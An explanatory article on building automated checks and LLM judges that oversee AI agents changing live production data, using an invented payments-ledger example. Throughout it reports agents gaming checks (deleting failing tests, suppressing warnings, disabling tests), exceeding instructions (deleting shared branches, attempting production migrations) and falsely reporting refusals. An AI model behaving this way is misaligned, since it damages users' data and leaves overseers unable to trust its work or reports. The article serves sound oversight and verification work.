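# What makes automated checks trustworthy when AI agents act on live production data

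## What an automated check does when no one reviews each step

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) that chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools, such as reading a file, running a command, sending a message or changing a database record. Until recently, a person usually reviewed an agent's work before it took effect. During 2026, many software teams replaced this review with an automated check, which accepts or rejects the agent's proposed action or finished work.

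Most agent work without step-by-step review happens in programming, where an agent edits its own copy of the code and a bad edit means some rework. Some of it now involves live production data, such as the customer databases, payment ledgers and server configurations that a business is running on. If a check wrongly approves a change there, the error enters records that people and other programs are already using.

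### One action, from proposal to live data

In an invented case that we'll call the ledger example, a company's agent corrects its payments ledger. Each morning a payment processor sends a file of the payments it handled, and the ledger should match that file. The agent finds two $120 payments from one customer in the ledger, but only one in the file. It looks up both entries, concludes that somebody booked the payment twice, and drafts, but does not yet apply, a correction that removes $120 with the reason "duplicate".

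The check now examines the draft. Part of the check may be deterministic, meaning it uses fixed rules or computations that give the same verdict on the same input. *Loop Engineering*, a practitioner's essay by Mitra, lists some for bank reconciliation: matched entries must net to zero, every transaction must appear exactly once, and the reason must come from a closed list. Another part may be an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the draft and gives a verdict. Fixed rules are usually the safer foundation, but they cover only what someone has managed to write as a rule.

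If the check accepts the correction, the software posts it. This is the commit, the moment an action changes live data or has an effect outside the system. The customer's account now shows one payment, and the evening's billing run uses the new figure. But suppose the customer really had paid twice, and the processor reported the second payment a day late. Then the correction made the ledger match the file and satisfied every rule, but it erased a real payment, so the customer gets a reminder for money already paid.

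If the check rejects a draft, the draft normally goes back to the agent. A loop is a program that runs the agent again, with or without feedback, until the check accepts a draft or the program reaches a limit. The word causes some confusion because it can also mean the cycle inside every coding agent, in which the agent calls a tool, reads the result, calls another, and announces that the work is done. *The Coming Loop*, a sceptical developer's essay, separates this inner cycle from an outer one, in which the surrounding software decides whether the work is done and can continue the session, start a new one, or hand the task to another machine. From here on, "loop" means the outer cycle.

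The limit on retries matters because some drafts will never pass. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such limit in the company's coding agent. When an action is rejected, the software tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three rejections in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If no one is available, it ends the process. Mitra would also limit spending and time, and detect when an agent keeps producing the same draft.

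Checks also run at different points. Claude Code's auto mode examines actions before they run. Its goal command runs a check whenever the agent tries to stop. An evaluator model tests whether the agent has met a condition the user set in advance, and sends it back to work if not. Checking this late does little harm when the agent is editing a private copy of code, but it may be too late for a ledger, since the agent could already have committed dozens of corrections. The check can raise an alarm about those changes but can't prevent them. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, reserves the term "structural gate" for a check that work cannot get past without approval, as opposed to one that only advises.

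### Why live data is harder than a test suite

A programmer who gives an agent a bug to fix often already has a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. The tests aren't perfect. Mitra has seen a loop delete a failing test after being told to make the tests pass. Still, they come close to supplying ground truth, which is whether an action was right, as established by something more reliable than the check.

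Data work rarely comes with a ready-made test of whether the result is correct. Mitra describes two projects, one that merged a fragmented estate of tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and another that migrated tens of thousands of analysts' notebooks to a new form. No existing test could show whether the tables had merged correctly or whether a migrated notebook still meant the same thing. For the notebooks, the strongest available check was to run the old and new versions on the same data and compare the outputs. Because that takes computing time for every notebook, Mitra recommends checking all of the work with rules that need little computation, running the full comparison on a sample weighted towards the risky cases, and having people review whatever the rules flag.

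A ledger can balance and still be wrong. Two wrong entries that cancel each other out will balance, and so will the ledger with the erased $120 payment, at least until the processor's next file arrives. Mitra therefore seems too quick to count ledger reconciliation among the easy cases on the grounds that the books either balance or they don't.

Live data can also change while the agent works. Programmers keep agents from overwriting each other's edits by giving each one a separate copy of the code. A company can copy its ledger too, but the correction still has to be made in the shared ledger. Suppose the agent reads a duplicate entry at 9:00 and the software commits the correction at 9:04. If a clerk removed the duplicate by hand at 9:02, the correction wrongly takes off another $120. A check that relied on the 9:00 figures would have accepted the correction, because it was right when the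 agent proposed it. The result of a check on live data therefore applies only to the data as it was when the check read it.

Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and used Claude to classify them. About 0.8% of the calls, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share may not carry over to other kinds of work, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes most edits easy to undo. In the ledger example, an accountant can reverse a wrong entry in a minute, but the reminder letter it triggered has already gone out.

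Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agent went beyond what the user wanted. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, it tried to run migrations (changes to the structure of the data) on a production database.

### Two kinds of error

A check can fail in two ways. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proposals it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right proposals it rejects.

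In the ledger example, which is invented, the agent proposes 10,000 corrections a day and 400 of them are wrong. The check accepts 98% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 2% and its false acceptance rate 5%. After one pass the day looks like this:

| Invented ledger example, one pass | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right corrections | 9,408 | 192 | 9,600 |
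| Wrong corrections | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 9,428 | 572 | 10,000 |

About 0.2% of the corrections that reach the ledger are wrong (20 of 9,428), whereas 4% would be wrong without the check. The check also rejects 572 corrections, of which 192, about a third, are right.

It is easy to confuse the 5% with the 0.2%. The first describes the check. The second describes what ends up in the ledger, and it depends on the agent as well. Write *p* for the share of proposals that are wrong, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. The share of accepted proposals that are wrong is then

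*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

which here gives 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.9408), or 0.2%. If the agent got worse and *p* doubled to 8%, the same check with the same error rates would let through 40 wrong corrections a day instead of 20. Someone who watched only the check would notice nothing.

The rejected third still has to be handled. Either a person sorts through the 572, or the loop sends them back to the agent and some of the 380 wrong ones get another chance to pass the check. The table covers only one attempt, so it includes neither the sorting nor the retries.

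Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic published both rates for the auto mode check, calling false acceptances "false negatives" and false rejections "false positives". A fast first stage, tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage to reconsider blocked actions cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised false acceptances to 17%. This is reasonable if interruptions are the main complaint, but not if a single bad action can damage a production database. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 real cases, of which the check missed about nine. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

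Vendors more often publish the share of actions their check blocks, which is a different quantity. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the equivalent check in the code editor Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it examines. The invented ledger check rejects 5.7% of proposed corrections. A check that rejected 572 corrections at random would have the same rejection rate, but would stop about 23 of the 400 wrong ones. To tell these two checks apart, someone has to find out which corrections were wrong, among both the rejected and the accepted ones.

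### How unattended loops became ordinary in 2026

Letting agents act without a person reviewing each step is a recent practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks, so the percentages are rough, but they indicate that people still supervised most of these agents closely.

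Programmers were already experimenting with longer loops. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) recalls that earlier in the year they tried hand-written scripts, including Geoff Huntley's "Ralph loop", mostly on personal projects where a failure would do little harm.

The practice of writing loops that prompt AI agents got its name in early June 2026. WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), dated June 2, summarizes an interview in which Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said he no longer prompts the agent himself and instead writes loops that do. On June 7, the developer Peter Steinberger posted a "monthly reminder" to stop prompting coding agents: "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents" (reproduced in sankalp, *To-loop or not loop*). The same day, Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) named the practice and defined it as replacing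 yourself as the person who prompts the agent. A day later, Cherny told a conference that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning and on some days managed tens of thousands (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he ...*).

Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide by the Claude Code team, describes a series of loops in which the user first hands over the checking, then the decision to stop, then the decision to start, and finally the prompt itself. At that last stage, an event or a schedule starts the agent with no human present in real time. The guide recommends this stage for recurring, well-defined work such as migrations.

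Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 a model-based check would replace approval of each action in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Cursor also made its own check the default for new users.

Anthropic's argument for the change was that human approval had stopped working. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. This is strong evidence against relying on people who click through prompts all day, but weaker evidence against human review in general, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of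 the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so people do seem to look carefully when the question is worth their attention.

How far the practice has spread from code to live records is less certain. Its promoters are cautious about such use. Osmani warned in June that "done" is "a claim and not a proof", and he still closely watches any task that touches security or finance. In its August announcement, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

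### What to ask of a check

Someone deciding whether the invented ledger check may run alone would have to ask these questions, roughly in this order, because a weak early answer undermines the later ones.

1. What does the check have to establish about a correction, and what evidence does it read? The late payment got past a check that read only the processor's file.
2. Does it tend to err on the same corrections as the agent? If both trust the same incomplete file, it will.
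3. Can anything reach the ledger without passing the check first?
4. Which kinds of wrong correction can it detect at all, and which would it accept every time?
5. How often does it err, measured against what ground truth? When does a change in the agent or the data make that measurement out of date?
6. What happens to the 572 rejected corrections once the loop sends them back?
7. How many records, or how much money, can the 20 wrong corrections affect before somebody finds them, and how much of that can anyone reverse?
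8. Which corrections may therefore go through without review, and what would end that permission?

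## Deciding what the check must establish and what evidence it reads

An accountant can follow the instruction "Remove duplicate payments from the ledger" by relying on training and habit to decide what counts as a duplicate and whether entries may be deleted or must be reversed. A program can't test whether an agent has followed the instruction until someone settles those questions in an acceptance condition, a statement about the data that a program can find true or false.

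### From a goal to an acceptance condition

On live data, the check's condition must specify three things: the end state the action must produce, the data that must stay unchanged, and the actions the agent may take to get there.

A check must define the required end state exactly. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate software through its screens, includes a task in which the agent must filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros. The check passes only if both filters are set on the invoices table, not on the similar tables of orders and payouts beside it, and the agent has pressed Apply. The benchmark lists near misses for every task, such as choosing the right filters but never applying them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, because otherwise an agent can claim success for a state that already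 existed.

When people write a check, they most easily forget to cover the data that must stay unchanged. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on simulated service-desk databases and compared the full database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to stop until an advisory board approved a change. Three of the models made 20 damaging changes, and the task's own check scored 18 of those runs as successes. It queried only the two fields named in the goal, while the models had edited others, such as the description or the closing notes. In one run of another task, the agent reassigned 189 cases it should not have touched. Khurdi built the tasks to provoke damage, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work, but they do show how a check that covers only the goal can miss it. The remedy is to compare the whole database and list only what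 may differ, such as timestamps.

Rules about allowed actions are necessary because an agent can reach an acceptable end state through forbidden actions. If an agent pushes a change through without the board's approval, someone can reset the status field afterwards, but Khurdi points out that the reset doesn't supply the missing approval.

For the invented ledger example, in which the agent wants to remove one of two $120 payments, the whole condition might look like this:

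| Part | Condition (invented ledger example) | Evidence the check reads |
|---|---|---|
| End state | A new entry of −$120 reverses exactly one of the two payments | The ledger after a trial run of the correction |
| End state | The processor handled only one payment | The processor's files for that day and the next two |
| Unchanged | Every other entry, and every other customer's balance | The ledger before and after the trial run, row by row |
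| Unchanged | Both payments still stand as the agent read them | The ledger at the moment of the commit |
| Allowed actions | The agent may post a reversal of up to $500 in the open month. It may not edit or delete entries, or touch the processor's files | The database's own log of the agent's commands |

A trial run is possible because most business databases let a program make a change provisionally, inspect the result, and then keep or cancel it.

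The condition about the processor's later files would have caught the late payment that the simpler check in the previous section missed, but it also delays the check's result by two days. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) handles such delays by letting each check return true, false or unknown, so the software can hold a correction or recheck it later instead of rejecting it.

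The two-day wait and the $500 limit are policies that somebody in the company has to choose, because they don't follow from the data. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks for synthetic businesses, can compute the right ledger for each business only because its designers first set the list of accounts, the accounting policies and the tax assumptions.

### Where the right answer comes from

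In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, explains the problem with a function that identifies leap years. The function returns false for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but no rule settles whether a particular customer paid twice, and the ledger and the processor's file may both be wrong.

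Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in order to defend a check's verdict. It may be a written specification, another program, a person's decision, or only what a language model absorbed in training. Suppose the ledger check treats two payments of the same amount by the same customer on the same day as duplicates. The company's accounting manual may contain that rule, or a model may have guessed it while writing the check. The code would be identical, but if the model guessed the rule, the company has nothing to point to when a customer complains. Just over half of the studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed reach a verdict without any specification.

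When nobody can supply the full answer, testers use what *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls partial test oracles, which can judge only some of a program's results. Four substitutes for ground truth are useful in data work.

The check that takes the least effort tests an invariant, a condition that every correct change preserves, such as debits equalling credits. A control total is similar. The payment processor reports the total value of the payments it handled that day, and the ledger must show the same sum. Totals can't detect errors that move amounts around without changing the sum. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official checks of several agent benchmarks and found one, for a data-loading task, that compared five aggregate counts. It gave full marks even when every transaction had been assigned to "unknown customer". A ledger check that used only a daily total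 would miss the same error, but totals per customer would catch it.

If the agent is replacing a program that already works, the check can compare the old and new outputs, as in Mitra's notebook migration. This is called differential testing. For example, if an agent rewrites the company's billing query, the new query must produce the same invoices from last month's ledger as the old one. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) describes a tool, Pankti, that derives expected results from what a program did in production. Both methods treat the old behaviour as correct, so the check will enforce any mistakes the old program made and reject intended improvements unless somebody lists them as exceptions.

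Metamorphic tests don't need a known correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For example, the agent should propose the same corrections after someone shuffles the lines of the processor's file or adds an unrelated payment to both the file and the ledger. A failure shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but not which one. Passing doesn't prove that the outputs are correct, because an agent that always relies on an incomplete file will make the same mistake whatever order the lines are in.

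The last substitute is a verified sample, often called a golden dataset. Accountants take, say, 300 past discrepancies, trace each one to bank statements, and record the right correction. The company can then compare the agent's corrections with theirs, or measure how often the check accepts corrections the accountants know are wrong. The sample is the closest of the four to ground truth, but it can't show whether a new correction for a customer outside the sample is right, so the company also needs checks that run on every correction.

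### Reading the system, not the agent's report

A check that relies on the agent's own account of what happened will accept a false report. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but declared that it had refused. Anyone grading by the agent's closing statement would have counted those 12 runs as safe refusals. Most other models did their damage openly, so this false reporting may be limited to one family of models. Khurdi had expected it to be general and reports that the data contradicted this.

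An agent can also mislead by accurately describing incomplete data. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a database for reachable accounts, receives a first batch of 100 rows, and reports "100 reachable accounts" when the database has more. A ledger agent makes the same mistake if it reads only the first batch of the processor's file and reports no second payment. A check working from the agent's notes would repeat the mistake, so the check has to run its own query and determine whether the result is complete.

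*StateAct* (2026) applies this separation at the end of each task. When the agent reports that it has finished, a second model gets the original instruction and read-only access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons. It must find and inspect the file or database that the instruction names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

Some requirements, such as telling a customer about a fee before charging it, leave no record in the data, so the check has to read the conversation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use the conversation as evidence only where the stored data can't show whether a requirement was met. In a banking task from their study, the agent had to verify the customer's identity. One check accepted a run because the customer had given a date of birth in the chat, although the bank's database contained no record of a verification.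 A check that gave precedence to the database rejected the same run, as did the official check.

Even direct readings can mislead if they come from the wrong place or time. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested this with agents that configure networks. Their system, EvidenceNet, decides whether a configuration job is complete. For each network property, a person specifies in advance which router to query, the exact query, how to interpret the result, and when the result goes out of date. Trusted software, not the agent, collects the results.

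The researchers replayed the commands from 45 agent runs, 32 of which left the network in the required state. A check that had only the commands and their immediate results could not confirm any of the 32, because a router can accept a command without the new routes reaching the other routers. EvidenceNet queried the network afterwards and agreed with a separate evaluator on all 45 runs. The researchers then prepared 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a swapped record, or dated from before a fault. EvidenceNet rejected all 27 using fixed rules on origin and date, whereas a check that read only the content accepted every one.

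For the invented ledger check, this means fetching the processor's file from the processor rather than from the agent's working folder, and rereading the two payments just before the commit. The researchers acknowledge that even a faithfully collected reading is false if the router or the processor reports something false.

### Fixed rules and LLM judges on the same evidence

EvidenceNet requires evidence to pass an LLM judge as well as the fixed rules. To test what the judge added, Zhang, Huang and Qiu made four copies of each of six sound sets of records and planted one defect in each copy. The defects, all visible in the text, were an outdated snapshot, output attributed to a command that was not on the list, an observation that a later one contradicted, and a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Two judges, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed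 every set three times without being told which ones had defects.

Both judges accepted all 24 altered sets, every time. A small program with fixed rules rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

The rules succeeded completely in this test, but the researchers had written them for exactly these four defects. EvidenceNet's regular rules had also let all 24 sets through, because nobody had thought to cover such cases. The experiment therefore supports writing a rule once a team can describe a defect precisely, instead of hoping that a judge will notice it. It provides little evidence about defects that nobody has foreseen, where a judge is supposed to be most useful, and it tested only two models on six small network tasks.

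Model judges are also erratic, even on numeric comparisons that a single line of code would get right. Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined the single model that judges all 500 tasks in the MCP-Atlas benchmark. When they submitted the same answer twice, with the model's randomness set to zero, the verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge's instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40.

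The same audit contains the best argument for using judges. When the researchers reworded correct answers, the judge wrongly rejected them on 47 of the 500 tasks, so it accepted about nine in ten. A rule requiring an exact text match would have rejected nearly all of them. In the ledger example, suppose a customer writes, "The second one was for my sister's order, please leave it." A judge with access to the customer's emails might find that sentence, which no rule about amounts and dates would catch.

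### What a ranking of checks can and can't tell

Practitioners often rank checks by type. Mitra proposes a ladder of six rungs and advises pushing every check as far up it as possible. The first two columns of the table below show the ladder, and the third gives an invented ledger correction for each rung that would pass the check and still be wrong.

| Type of check, best first | Mitra's assessment | A wrong ledger correction that passes (invented) |
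|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checks | Cannot be gamed | −$120 for the wrong customer, in a valid format |
| Unit, property and golden tests | Hard to game if independent | A payment that arrived late, when no test covers late payments |
| Schema, contract and invariant checks | Catch structural drift | Two wrong entries that cancel out |
| Static analysis and policy rules | Partial coverage | A $900 reversal split in two to stay under the $500 limit |
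| LLM judge with a rubric and ground truth | Gameable, needs an anchor | A wrong amount with a confident explanation |
| LLM judge without ground truth, or human taste | Most gameable | Almost anything with a plausible reason |

An agent can satisfy a fixed rule without doing the work. Besides the loop that deleted a failing test, Mitra describes one that was told to reduce the warnings from a code-quality tool and did so by adding comments that suppressed them. Mitra's claim that every check moved up the ladder "cannot be gamed" is therefore true only in the sense that an agent can't talk its way past such a check. Authoritative prose may well sway a judge, but it can't persuade a compiler to accept a program.

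The audit by Zhang, Bai and colleagues found similar holes in checks that experts had carefully written for a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. One official check for a statistics task searched the agent's script for five text patterns. A single line of code that never runs matched all five, and the check passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. Of 82 fixed checks in the benchmark, the researchers confirmed by experiment that 27 either accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. The auditors were looking for such holes, and an agent with honest instructions may never find them. A loop that keeps whatever passes the check is more likely to find them, as Mitra himself warns.

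The ladder conflates how hard a verdict is to sway with how much of the goal it covers. A type check cannot be swayed, but it covers almost none of the goal. The ladder also ignores Mughal and Bilal's question about where a check gets its authority, so an invariant from the accounting manual would sit on the same rung as one that a model made up. Mitra's advice works better when applied separately to each line of the acceptance condition. That means testing each line with the highest rung that can test it, and keeping lines that only a judge can test.

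Spotify uses roughly this arrangement for agents that change code across thousands of its software components. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, fixed checks for formatting, building and testing run first. The agent can call them while it works but doesn't know what they contain, and if one fails, the software doesn't submit the change to the engineers. An LLM judge then compares the finished change with the original instruction. Spotify added the judge because some agents went beyond their task, for example by restructuring code or switching off unreliable tests. The build and test checks couldn't detect this, since the restructured code still worked.

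Spotify reports that, across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoes about a quarter, and the agent then corrects course half the time. About one session in eight therefore never passes the judge. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so we don't know how many vetoes were justified. Its engineers say the most common trigger was an agent going outside its instructions, which is the problem they wanted the judge to catch.

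### When a model writes the check

Writing an acceptance condition for every task takes time, which is a reason to have a model do it. Veritas is the most detailed test of this approach so far. It supplies a coding agent with instructions and reference material. The agent receives a task and the starting data, then writes a program to judge other agents' attempts. The agent never sees a correct solution, the official check, or any attempt.

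Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave the agent three aids. The first is a list of the evidence the finished check can read, with the rule that stored data overrides conversation. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules, for requirements the task doesn't mention. The third is a page of nine principles, such as using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

The researchers measured how well the generated checks agreed with official verdicts, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official check was demonstrably wrong. They used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

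κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two verdicts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one accepts. The invented ledger check judges 9,788 of 10,000 corrections correctly, or 97.9%. With *p*ₑ at 90.7%, its kappa is 0.77. A check that accepted everything would be correct on about 96% of the same corrections but have a kappa of 0.

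The next table compares Veritas with the best of seven ordinary coding agents that wrote checks without the three aids, all running on the same model. A missing verdict counts as an error.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Veritas | Best without the aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and bank customer service (τ²-bench) | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Fixing bugs in real code (SWE-bench Verified) | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
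| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The lead is modest, and repeat runs of a single setup on the customer-service tasks differed by 0.04 to 0.08. With another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the vendor's own coding agent did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them. The direction of the errors seems more robust than the lead. On the command-line tasks, Veritas's checks rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent had done nothing and 89% of attempts with cut or corrupted output, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct.

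Official checks, most of them written by people, tended instead to be too lenient. On 33 of 146 customer-service tasks, the official check accepted at least one attempt that had skipped a step or got a detail slightly wrong, and on 23 more it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

The case studies suggest that generated checks are so strict because a model that lacks the right answer often guesses one and writes a check that accepts nothing else. In an airline task, a coding agent writing a check needed to know how many free bags a silver member gets on a basic fare. It searched the stored reservations, found no bags on any such fare, and concluded that the allowance was zero. But the reservations recorded only what earlier travellers had booked, not what the airline allowed, so the check rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the rule library, the same agent found a related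 baggage rule and got the number right. However, that rule came from another task in the same benchmark, and a company's own library may not contain anything so close.

Telling the agent to be more thorough would probably make this worse. When the researchers removed the nine principles but kept the other two aids, the agent wrote more requirements into its checks and rejected more correct work, and its kappa on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

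For live data, a check that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient, but only up to a point. If the invented ledger check rejected valid corrections as often as Veritas's checks rejected reference solutions on the command-line tasks, it would turn away about 5,280 of the 9,600 valid corrections every day. Someone would soon loosen it, probably in a hurry. It is better to treat a generated check as a draft and have an accountant review it line by line, asking where each requirement came from.

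## Making the check's errors independent of the agent's

In the airline task described above, a model wrote a check based on a wrong guess that silver members get no free bags. If the same model had been booking the flight, it would probably have made the same guess, and the check would have passed the wrong allowance. A check that shares the agent's errors mostly confirms the agent's assumptions. Independence is the degree to which a check's errors are unrelated to those of the agent or of another check.

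### What a check can share with the agent

A check and an agent can have five things in common, and each lets through a different kind of error.

| What they share | A wrong correction that passes (invented ledger example) | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both mistake a refund code for a payment code, a confusion they learned in training | Use a different model, or fixed rules |
| Conversation | The agent noted early on that "this customer often double-pays", and the judge treats the remark as a fact | Start the judge in a new session |
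| Input data | Both read a processor's file that lacks the late payment | Compare with a source that fails separately, such as the bank statement |
| Specification | The manual calls equal payments on one day duplicates, and both apply this to a customer who bought two tickets | Test a different requirement, such as payments matching orders |
| Authors | One accountant wrote the agent's instructions and the check's rules, and forgot that some customers pay by instalments | Have somebody else write the rules without seeing the instructions |

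Changing one of these doesn't change the other four. Two models from rival companies, running in separate sessions, will both approve the removal of the late $120 payment if both read the same incomplete file. A deterministic check doesn't use the agent's model, but it can still rely on the same manual, file and accountant. Most of the experiments vary only the model, the easiest of the five to change, so there is much less evidence about the others.

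### What a second check is worth

Suppose the company in the invented ledger example adds a second check with the same 5% false acceptance rate, and posts a correction only if both checks accept it. The first check lets through 20 of the day's 400 wrong corrections. If the two checks' errors were unrelated, the second would accept 5% of those 20, so one wrong correction a day would reach the ledger.

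In general, if both checks have a false acceptance rate of *p*, the chance that both accept a wrong proposal is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

where φ (phi) is the correlation between their errors on wrong proposals. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two checks always accept the same wrong proposals. The last column of the table assumes that false rejections have the same correlation.

| Error correlation φ | Wrong corrections both checks accept, per day | Right corrections at least one check rejects, per day |
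|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 380 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 343 |
| 0.39 | 8 | 307 |
| 1 | 20 | 192 |

At φ = 0.39, a second check accepts 42% of the wrong corrections that got past the first, although it accepts only 5% of all wrong corrections. The rate is higher after the first check because that check has already removed the wrong corrections that both checks catch easily. The table also shows a drawback of independence, since two checks that err in different places reject almost twice as many right corrections as one check alone.

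The formula describes two checks. With a single check, the false acceptance rate already includes the effect of any dependence between the check's errors and the agent's, provided the company measured that rate on the agent's own mistakes. A rate measured on another model's mistakes may be much too low.

### When a model checks its own work

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more readily models accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. It tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, including its own, in a new session and without being told which model had produced them. Some models accept almost any answer, and some produce errors that are easier to accept, so the researchers adjusted for both. After the adjustment, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer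 were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own.

Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a 5% false acceptance rate means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the invented company measured its 5% on another model's wrong corrections, then ran the check on the agent's own model. Multiplying the odds by factors of the size Jin and colleagues found would raise the rate to between 11% and 31%, and between 44 and 124 wrong corrections a day would pass instead of 20. The real factors for a ledger could be smaller. The six models they tested were poor judges, accepting 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and a strong model reading plain numbers may behave differently. But the effect had the same direction in all six, so a company should assume it exists until its own measurements show otherwise.

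A judge that can't see the agent's answer has to work out its own before comparing the two, but it can still repeat the agent's errors. When Jin and colleagues tested this on image questions the model had already got wrong, it made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the answer prevents it from influencing the judge, but the model still has the same weaknesses in reading the image.

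### Checks by different models

A different model should have different weaknesses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In one comparison, Claude reviewed the work in a new session and found 56 of the 150 errors, while GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two separate reviews by Claude found a combined 64, or 42.7%.

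The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The measurement also has problems. The 56.7% is the result for the best of several possible pairings, and the lowest was 44.7%. The program that matched reviews to planted errors searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English, so it may have missed some of the errors Claude found.

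Even this useful pair did not err independently. Both reviewers missed 65 errors, whereas unrelated misses would have left about 54.

Adding more models helps less than one might hope because their errors tend to be correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

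A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes. Averaging *k* unrelated votes divides their random variation by *k*, but if the votes are correlated, the variation falls only as far as it would with

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

unrelated ones. For nine judges, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation can never raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

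The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine judges with the same individual error rates, but independent errors, would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A company that posted a correction whenever nine such judges agreed would have much weaker evidence than it appeared to have.

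Some of these may not have been real errors, because people often disagree about such sentences and the majority of annotators isn't always right. Kohli controlled for this by comparing items with similar levels of human disagreement. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely, and at most about a third of the corresponding gaps in two other datasets. A separate test in which the judges chose the better of two responses gave 2.0 effective votes. Giving the better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the gap, even when the weights were based on the correct answers.

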